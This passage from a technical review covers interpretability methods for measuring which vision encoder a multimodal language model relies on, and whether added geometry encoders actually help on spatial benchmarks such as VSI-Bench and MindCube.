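Gradients have been unreliable in related models, so their results need checking. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) notes that gradient methods are sensitive to noise, to effects that accumulate over long sequences and to imbalance between image and text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing internal values in two robot-control models, and also measured the true effect to find out where the estimate was inaccurate and for which model it could be trusted. With only two to five encoders, a researcher can measure every true effect.

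### Swapping one encoder's features

Activation patching measures these effects by copying internal values from one run of a model into another. Applied to a single encoder, it would work as follows:

1. Take two images that differ in one fact, such as signs that read "Elm Street" and "Oak Street" in the same scene.
2. Run the model on both and save each encoder's features.
3. Run it on the Elm image again, but with one encoder's features from the Oak image.
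4. Record how far the log-odds move towards "Oak".

With x for the Elm image and x′ for the Oak image, the effect of encoder k is

Eₖ = [s(x) − s(x with stream k from x′)] / [s(x) − s(x′)]

Zero means that the swap changed nothing, and one means that it had the same effect as changing the whole image. Two encoders require four runs. The log-odds here are invented:

| CLIP receives | ConvNeXt receives | Log-odds of "Elm" against "Oak" |
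|---|---|---|
| Elm | Elm | 6 |
| Elm | Oak | 4 |
| Oak | Elm | −3 |
| Oak | Oak | −6 |

Starting from the Elm image, swapping CLIP's features lowers the log-odds by 9 out of 12, an effect of 0.75, and swapping ConvNeXt's lowers them by 2, an effect of 0.17. Starting from the Oak image and swapping in the Elm features gives effects of 0.83 for CLIP and 0.25 for ConvNeXt. The averages over both directions are 0.79 for CLIP and 0.21 for ConvNeXt, which add up to one. These averages are Shapley values computed with another image's features in place of blank features.

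Like resampling, this test avoids zeros but combines features from different images. However, if only one word differs, the two encoders' features are consistent with each other on everything else in the picture.

Studies of other model components provide methods for such a test. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied conflicts between what an image shows and what a model has learned to expect, such as a blue strawberry. It patched in both directions and counted how often the top answer flipped. That count is easier to interpret than log-odds, but it misses effects too small to change the answer.

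Making the image pairs is the harder part. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used a segmentation tool and an image editor to change only the object, attribute or relation that a question asked about. They inspected the edited images and discarded about 10 percent because the edit had failed or changed something else. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. A test of encoders should apply this filter with the image changed for all encoders, because keeping only questions whose answer changes when the swap is made for a single encoder would guarantee the result.

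A swap also needs controls. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) swapped a model's stored image information in a counting task. Replacing the information with a fresh copy from the same image left the output identical in all 59 checks, so the replacement procedure did not affect the output. In another control, the new image differed in the colour of one object but not in the count. The equivalent for street signs would be to swap in ConvNeXt features from a picture with the same sign but a repainted car. If that also moved the log-odds, part of the measured effect would come from the mismatch between the pictures, not from the word on the sign.

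The closest published experiment uses sound and video as the streams. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni 7B the video from one example and the sound from another. Shuffling the video across examples lowered accuracy much more than shuffling the sound, even on questions about both. But random shuffling changes many facts at once, so it can't show which fact the model took from which stream.

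### A conflict test with two images

The two middle rows of the log-odds table are conflicts because CLIP and ConvNeXt receive different signs. The model's answers in these cases are a simple test of which encoder it uses, and the same test works for objects and layouts.

| Question | First encoder's image | Second encoder's image |
|---|---|---|
| What does the sign say? | "Elm Street" | "Oak Street" |
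| What is on the table? | A cup | A bowl in the same place |
| Is the cup left or right of the plate? | Cup on the left | Cup on the right |

Each pair of images needs two runs, with the images swapped between the encoders in the second. Otherwise, a model that tends to output "Oak" could seem to rely on whichever encoder received the Oak sign.

| Result over both runs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
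| The answer always matches the first encoder's image | The model takes this fact mainly from the first encoder |
| The answer is the same word both times | The model prefers that word, or the two streams are nearly balanced |
| The answer matches a different encoder on different pairs | Reliance depends on the picture, for instance on the size of the letters |
| The model gives a third answer or an unreadable one | The streams interact, or the mismatch disrupts the model |

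The log-odds help interpret the second result. If exchanging the images changes them a lot without changing their sign, one encoder has more influence than the other, but the preference for a word outweighs this difference.

It also helps to check that both facts are available to the model. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) trained small classifiers on the model's internal values, one to recover what an image showed and one to recover what its contradictory caption said. It also measured how clearly the internal values grouped by each source. The more clearly they grouped by the source the prompt asked about, relative to the misleading one, the more accurate the answers were (r = 0.94). In a test of encoders, the classifiers could use each stream just before the projector. If the letters are too small for CLIP's features to distinguish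 the two signs, an answer that follows ConvNeXt shows only that CLIP's features lacked the needed information.

Based on the masking results, Cambrian-1's answers about text should follow ConvNeXt. Prismatic is the more interesting case because Karamcheti and colleagues credit DINOv2's spatial information for its better bounding boxes but did not test this. If SigLIP received an image with the cup on the left and DINOv2 received one with the cup on the right, the model's box around the cup would show which encoder determined its position. The same test could work on a robot controlled by OpenVLA, which, according to *ROCKET* (2026), joins the same two encoders in the same way. OpenVLA divides each dimension of its movements into 256 steps, so a researcher could measure which cup the arm moves towards. The test would also suit a model with an added geometry encoder.

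A conflict shows which encoder the model follows when the two disagree. It doesn't show that the model needs that encoder when they agree, because the model might read the sign just as well from the other encoder.

### Evidence that a model encodes but does not use

Information from an encoder may pass through the projector and still have no effect on the answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, measured how often this happens in two single-encoder models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered incorrectly, they checked whether its visual tokens contained evidence of both the object and the right answer.

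They looked for evidence of an attribute by applying the language model's output layer to the visual tokens at every depth, which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly each token supports each word. If "red" tended to rank above the other colours in the region of a traffic light, a small classifier counted the colour as encoded. They found evidence in an estimated 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. The lower bounds, allowing for classifier mistakes, were 77.5 and 61.0 percent, though these depend on an assumption about how the classifiers respond to clearer and noisier images.

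Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention to the object's region. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors with evidence and 12 percent of those without it. The difference supports their method, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object can't explain all of them.

To apply this method to several encoders, a researcher would need classifiers for each stream before the projector, because the streams are already mixed in the visual tokens after it. The researcher could then swap one stream and repeat the measurement after the projector to test whether information from that encoder reaches the language model.

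*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) tested Prismatic models with a single encoder, measuring how well classifiers could recover facts about an image before and after the language model processed it. With SigLIP, recovery of the object's category improved by 1.9 percent. With DINOv2, it changed by no more than 0.4 percent. The paper concludes that the language model can use features from an encoder trained on text but is unaffected by features from other encoders. The SigLIP and DINOv2 models were trained separately, so only a test on the fused version could show whether SigLIP's features help the language model use DINOv2's.

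### Repair and causal tracing inside the model

A language model can also make up for weak visual features, which makes small losses from masking harder to interpret. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in LLaVA and similar models built on CLIP. They blocked attention between the patches that show a part and the rest of the image, then applied the output layer to those patches and measured how highly the part's name ranked.

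Blocking attention only in the language model barely changed the scores, so CLIP had already supplied most of the information. Blocking it in both CLIP and the language model caused a large drop. When attention was blocked only in CLIP, the largest model regained most of the lost score, because its language model could identify the part from the surrounding patches.

In a fused model, a second encoder could produce the same recovery. To separate the two explanations, one could weaken CLIP in this way and also block attention among the visual tokens in the language model. If the model still recognised the ear, the other encoder had probably supplied the information at that patch. If not, the language model had been rebuilding it from other patches.

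Researchers can use causal tracing to look for the important patches inside an encoder. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) added noise to images, restored the internal values of one patch at a time and measured how much of the original output this recovered. In CLIP, the patches with the largest effects were hardly more likely than others to overlap with the object in question (a correlation of 0.062 over 100 samples).

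Their overlap score makes this harder to interpret because it divides the shared area by the combined area of the patch and the object's box. A patch completely inside a box of 20 patches scores only 0.05, so one of the paper's examples of poor overlap, an influential patch with a score of 0.049, could lie entirely on the object. Other influential patches had no overlap at all, which is better evidence. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.05 for DeepSeek-VL but doesn't separate the model's two encoders. Restoring patches in one encoder while the other still receives the noisy image would separate their effects.

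Other studies locate the layers of the language model where visual information matters. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) and *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replace all the visual tokens at one layer with those from another image. In a fused model this replaces the information from every encoder at once, but a researcher could combine it with a swap before the projector. She could give the model ConvNeXt features from the Oak sign, then restore the original visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards. If the answer returned to "Elm", the layers before that one had not yet passed on enough of ConvNeXt's information to decide the answer.

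Circuit tracing aims for a more detailed account of a single answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied it to Gemma-3-4B, which has one SigLIP encoder. They replaced part of each language-model layer with a transcoder, a network trained to give nearly the same output using a few active units that are easier to interpret. They then held the attention weights and other nonlinear factors at their values for one prompt, which makes the model linear around that input. The contribution of unit s to a later unit t is then

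A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is its effect on t per unit of activity. The resulting graph starts at the tokens that enter the language model. To distinguish encoders, it would have to start before the projector, with each visual token split into one part per encoder while the projector's nonlinear factors stay fixed. The fused model would need its own transcoders, and people would still have to interpret the units. The graph's main paths would also need testing with real swaps, since these would change the fixed factors.

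## Testing whether spatial questions use an added geometry encoder

DINOv2 is the usual source of spatial detail in the models described so far, but it contributes little to Cambrian-1's Vision-Centric answers. Since 2025, several research groups have added a geometry encoder, a more specialised network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from ordinary pictures. The evidence that models use it is mixed. In one study, adding a geometry encoder raised the average score by less than half a point. In another, giving the model the wrong camera positions lowered its accuracy by 26 points.

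### How geometry features reach the language model

The most common geometry encoder is VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer), which predicts where each camera was and how far away each surface is. In the usual arrangement, described in *Render to Reason* (2026), an ordinary encoder such as SigLIP processes each picture or video frame separately, while VGGT processes all of them together. VGGT outputs a grid of feature vectors for each frame and a vector for the camera's position and direction.

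The model then combines these features with the ordinary visual tokens. With V for the visual tokens and G for the geometry features, the simplest method is addition:

F = V + MLP(G)

where the MLP is a small trained network that gives G the right size. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, also describe a method for videos with moving objects. A few learned vectors first collect information from the question by cross-attention, then use it to pick out relevant geometry features. The model appends the result to the visual tokens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpaceMind*, use cross-attention differently: each visual token gathers geometry features from its own frame, and the model adds them to that token.

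In all three designs the language model still receives the ordinary visual tokens, so it can learn to answer without using the geometry features. If a model sums its visual streams, as *CoME-VL* does, a researcher could switch off the added stream by dropping its term from the sum.

### The spatial benchmarks

VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. In four of its eight tasks, the model answers with a number: how many objects there are, how far apart two of them are, how large an object is or how large the room is. The other four are multiple choice and cover relative distance, relative direction, route planning and the order in which objects appear.

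Numerical answers can receive partial credit. *ReTAC* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of ten limits on relative error, from 5 to 50 percent, that the answer meets. If the true distance is 5 metres and the model answers 5.6, the error is 12 percent, which is within eight of the ten limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

A model can score well on some tasks without using the video. *SpatialStack* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that always giving the most frequent answer scores 62.1 on counting and 47.9 on relative direction.

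DSR-Bench has 1,484 questions about 575 videos in which both the objects and the camera move. The questions cover speed and changing direction as well as distance. *MindCube* (2025) tests whether a model can combine a few still pictures into one layout. In its Rotation questions, the camera turns on the spot. In Around questions, the camera moves around the objects, so "left of" in one picture becomes "behind" in another. In Among questions, each picture shows the same central object in front of a different neighbour. A smaller version, MindCube-Tiny, has 1,050 questions.

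### Why plain fusion helped SpaceMind more than GeoSR

For their model, GeoSR, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without a geometry encoder on spatial questions. They used VGGT for static scenes and a similar network, π³, for moving ones. On VSI-Bench, the model scored 50.2 with plain fusion and 49.8 without geometry. On DSR-Bench, it scored 62.8 with plain fusion and 64.0 without geometry. The paper gives only one score for each version, so the 1.2-point drop, about 18 questions, could be chance.

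Fine-tuning raised the score on DSR-Bench far more than adding a geometry encoder did. The original Qwen model scored 23.5, and training it on spatial questions without a geometry encoder added 40 points.

In SpaceMind, Zhao and colleagues got a different result. They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, which scored 63.1 on VSI-Bench without VGGT and 66.8 with simple cross-attention to VGGT's features. The full SpaceMind model, which also uses the camera vector to control the fusion, scored 69.6. The table shows the results for simple cross-attention by task.

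| Task | Most frequent answer | GeoSR study, no geometry | GeoSR study, plain fusion | SpaceMind study, no geometry | SpaceMind study, plain fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 62.1 | 68.6 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
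| Relative direction | 47.9 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 72.9 | 85.2 |
| Route planning | 28.4 | 30.4 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 41.9 |
| Appearance order | 25.2 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 66.5 | 66.4 |

In SpaceMind, relative direction, absolute distance and room size account for 86 percent of the total gain. In the GeoSR study, the same three tasks improved by one to three points, and route planning improved by 3.6. The average hardly moved because appearance order fell by 3.6 points. That task asks when objects come into view, which does not require a 3D layout. The geometry encoder may therefore have helped a little on tasks that need a 3D layout and interfered with others, so the flat average is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

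The two studies differ in their language models, training data and fusion methods. Any of these could explain the gap, but training data is a strong candidate. SpaceMind's training set includes many questions in VSI-Bench's format, and the model trained on the full set twice, while GeoSR's model trained on its data once. Without geometry, the GeoSR study's model scored lower on relative direction questions than it would have by always giving the same answer. A model that has not learned to work out directions from a layout may gain little from a more accurate layout.

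*SpatialStack* suggests that addition is not the main problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added VGGT's features to Qwen3.5 in the same way and used some of the same training data as SpaceMind. The VSI-Bench score rose from 64.8 to 66.4, a gain between those of the other two studies. However, the average over four spatial benchmarks stayed at about 68.5 because the BLINK-Spatial score fell from 56.1 to 51.9.

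The choice of VGGT layer mattered too. Features from layer 23 produced the gain on VSI-Bench, while features from layer 11 slightly lowered that score. But layer 11 helped more than layer 23 on simpler questions about depth and distance, raising the average from 61.4 to 66.1. A model that gains nothing from one layer's features might still gain from another's.

### Training that forces the model to use geometry

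Zhang and colleagues think that their fine-tuned models answer from appearance without needing geometry. To change this, they replace 80 percent of the ordinary visual tokens with zeros half the time during training, so the model has to get the missing information from the geometry encoder. They choose these tokens at random for static scenes. For moving scenes, they choose the tokens where the question-guided attention to geometry is strongest. After training, the model receives all its visual tokens again.

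They also replace plain fusion with a gate:

α = σ(W[V; G] + b)

F = α ⊙ V + (1 − α) ⊙ G

V and G are the two streams after normalisation, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The gate can therefore use mostly geometry at one place in the image and mostly ordinary features at another.

| Hidden tokens in training | Fusion | VSI-Bench | DSR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
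| No | No geometry | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| No | Plain | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| No | Gated | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Yes | No geometry | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| Yes | Plain | 50.0 | 64.7 |
| Yes | Gated | 51.9 | 66.1 |

The complete method scores 2.1 points higher on each benchmark than the model without geometry or hidden tokens. On DSR-Bench, hiding tokens clearly made geometry more important. Plain fusion lowered the score by 1.2 points when training hid no tokens, but raised it by 6.6 points when training hid some. Most of that change occurred because hiding tokens lowered the score of the model without geometry by 5.9 points. Training can thus make a model depend on a stream without making it much more accurate.

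In the static results, however, plain fusion added 0.4 points on VSI-Bench whether or not training hid any tokens, so hiding tokens helped only in combination with the gate.

The size of the DSR-Bench gain also depends on how often training hides tokens. Hiding them 30 or 70 percent of the time instead of 50 gave scores of 64.9 and 64.5, both less than a point above the model without geometry. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on DSR-Bench itself, so the score of 66.1 at 50 percent may be somewhat optimistic.

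All these comparisons use separately trained models, so they don't show how much the finished GeoSR model relies on geometry. The gate's values can't show this either, just as Cambrian-1's attention shares couldn't show how much that model relied on each encoder.

### Missing and wrong camera poses in GeoReader

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, did change the geometry in a finished model. GeoReader gives the language model one extra token per picture for each kind of geometric information. The main test uses camera poses, meaning each camera's position and direction.

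Training has two stages. In the first, a small network called a Reader turns each pose into a token, and a frozen vision-language model has to describe the pose in words, such as how far the observer moved and turned. Only the Reader learns, so it has to produce tokens that the language model can already interpret. In the second stage, the Reader is frozen and the language model learns to answer spatial questions.

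Li and colleagues then tested one trained model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on MindCube-Tiny under three conditions. The pictures, questions and weights stayed the same.

| Camera poses | Correct answers out of 1,050 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 937 | 89.2% |
| Content set to zero | 811 | 77.2% |
| Shuffled between the pictures | 663 | 63.1% |

Zeroing the Reader's contribution left a learned placeholder at each position. The model had received only these placeholders at the start of the second stage, so they should disrupt it less than a stream of zeros disrupts Eagle. The 12-point loss is therefore reasonable evidence that the model uses the poses.

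Shuffling the poses is a stronger test than blanking them. When the poses are missing, a model can fall back on the pictures, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it was ignoring the poses. A large drop may come from the blank input itself. Shuffled poses still look like normal input, and they should lead a model that uses them to particular wrong answers. Suppose one picture shows a window to the right of the first view and another shows a desk behind the first view. If we swap the two poses, a model that uses them should answer that the desk is on the right.

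The shuffled score is also lower than the 68.6 percent of a model fine-tuned without any poses, so the wrong poses led the model to mistakes it could have avoided by using only the pictures. The test may understate the effect, because some shuffles may have changed little. For example, if four views are evenly spaced around a circle, moving every pose along by one place leaves all the turns relative to the first view unchanged.

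Accuracy alone can't show that the model followed the wrong poses, because a mismatch with the pictures could have confused it in other ways. Counting how often its answer matched the one implied by the shuffled poses, as in the conflict test with two images, would show whether it followed them. Li and colleagues give two examples in which the model's answer matched an ordinary error in the estimated geometry. In one, the estimated depths wrongly placed a car nearer than a trailer, and the model chose the car. In the other, an error in the estimated turns put the wrong view to the right, and the model named the objects in that view. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the model follows such errors.

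The poses came from MindCube's annotations, so the intervention doesn't test a geometry encoder directly. GeoReader's main models instead use poses and depths that another network, Depth Anything 3, estimates from the pictures. With those estimates, the same small model scored 81.1 percent. Li and colleagues report no zeroing or shuffling test for that version.

The paper does report results for plain VGGT fusion in the same setting, trained only on questions and answers. A cross-attention design modelled on an earlier system, VLM-3R, reached 86.1 percent, and one modelled on SpaceMind reached 81.1 percent, both far above the 68.6 percent without geometry. So a language model can learn to use VGGT's features from questions and answers alone, at least when the questions depend heavily on how the views fit together. The VLM-3R-style design also beat GeoReader with estimated poses, which weakens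 the case that a special Reader is necessary.

### 3DThinker's unused latents

GeoReader's comparison model, 3DThinker, behaved very differently. Before it answers, 3DThinker generates a series of internal vectors called latents, which are trained to resemble VGGT's features. Li and colleagues tested the publicly released version, which has completed only the first of two training stages.

The model scored 62.7 percent on MindCube-Tiny with its own latents and 62.9 percent with zeros instead. With latents from a question that had a different scene and a different correct answer, it scored 61.5 percent. The swap is the more convincing result. If the model relied on the latents, swapping them should have changed many of its answers to the wrong option, but it got only 12 fewer of the 1,050 questions right.

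However, 3DThinker generates its latents itself instead of getting them from a second encoder. VGGT supplies targets during training and does not run when the model answers a question. The model produces the latents from pictures it can already use directly, so they may contain nothing it still needs. The test shows that latents can resemble geometry features without being useful, but it can't show whether a model would ignore VGGT's own features. It also doesn't rule out that learning to produce the latents improved the rest of the model. 3DThinker's developers have not released the complete two-stage version, which scores 75.2 percent, so it is unknown whether that version uses its latents.

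### Why a geometry stream may go unused

If swapping a model's geometry features doesn't change its answers, there are at least three possible explanations. The ordinary encoder may supply enough spatial information, the language model may be unable to interpret the geometry features, or the model may be able to answer the questions using shortcuts that require neither encoder's features.

*Render to Reason* argues that the ordinary encoder's features contain enough spatial cues to answer many questions, so training on answers does little to make the model learn from geometry. GeoReader's results by question type partly fit this explanation. With estimated geometry and the same training data, accuracy on questions about distance, size and camera motion rose from 56.7 to 59.6 percent, while accuracy on all others rose only from 67.3 to 67.5 percent.

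The ordinary encoder is not enough for absolute distances, though. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave four models a written code of the scene's geometry in place of the video frames. Their scores on absolute distance rose from 34.2–43.2 to 65.4–67.3. Evidently, the models could use distances given in a readable form but had failed to get them from the frames. The code alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the models did best when given both the code and the frames.

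The form of the features also appears to matter. When Li and colleagues trained a Reader only on questions and answers, the model scored 54.7 percent on MindCube-Tiny, worse than with no poses. With the same poses, first training the Reader to produce tokens that a frozen model could describe raised the score to 76.4 percent. *3D-Aware VLMs with Implicit and Explicit Geometries* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that language models have trouble reading quantities from a geometry encoder's internal features.

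Their results suggest the difficulty is only partial. When the model drew 3D boxes around objects in video, internal geometry features raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, from 30.9 to 40.5. Adding depth maps from the same encoder raised it to 42.8, so the model had already learned to use much of the geometry without them. On VSI-Bench, the version with depth maps scored 47.6, barely more than the 47.3 of an earlier model with only internal features. As with DINOv2 in Prismatic, drawing more accurate boxes did not come with much improvement in answering questions.

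Shortcuts are a particular problem for VSI-Bench. A model may answer a question about a desk's width by giving the usual width of a desk, about 1.5 metres, without measuring the one in the video. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) trains simple predictors on the wording of questions and answer options to find these shortcuts. It also introduces VSI-Bench-Debiased, a subset of 2,362 questions chosen to reduce them. Filtering widened the gap between scores with and without the video, most of all for models that had scored well without it.

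Two spatial models in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) each scored 6.3 points lower on this subset than on the full benchmark. Some of that drop may come from a different mix of questions, because the filters removed 2.3 percent of the easy relative-direction questions and 85.7 percent of the medium ones.

Two further tests on the same model can distinguish between the explanations. One removes the video and all features computed from it, and the other adds the correct geometry in words.

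| Explanation | Score without any visual input | Score with the correct geometry added in words |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary encoder is enough | Falls sharply | Hardly changes |
| The language model can't read the features | Falls | Rises |
| The questions have shortcuts | Stays high | Hardly changes |

If the score rises when the model is given the geometry in words, a researcher should also check that a small classifier can recover the distances or poses from the geometry encoder's features. If it can't, a better interface between the encoder and the language model may not help.

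On MindCube-Tiny, adding descriptions of the camera poses to the prompt raised accuracy from 68.6 to 81.0 percent, so the ordinary encoder was not enough for that model. Neither GeoSR nor SpaceMind reports a test that describes the geometry in the prompt. For GeoSR, a useful first test would compare the versions with and without geometry on VSI-Bench-Debiased, one task at a time. If geometry helped more there than on the full benchmark, shortcuts had probably hidden part of its value.
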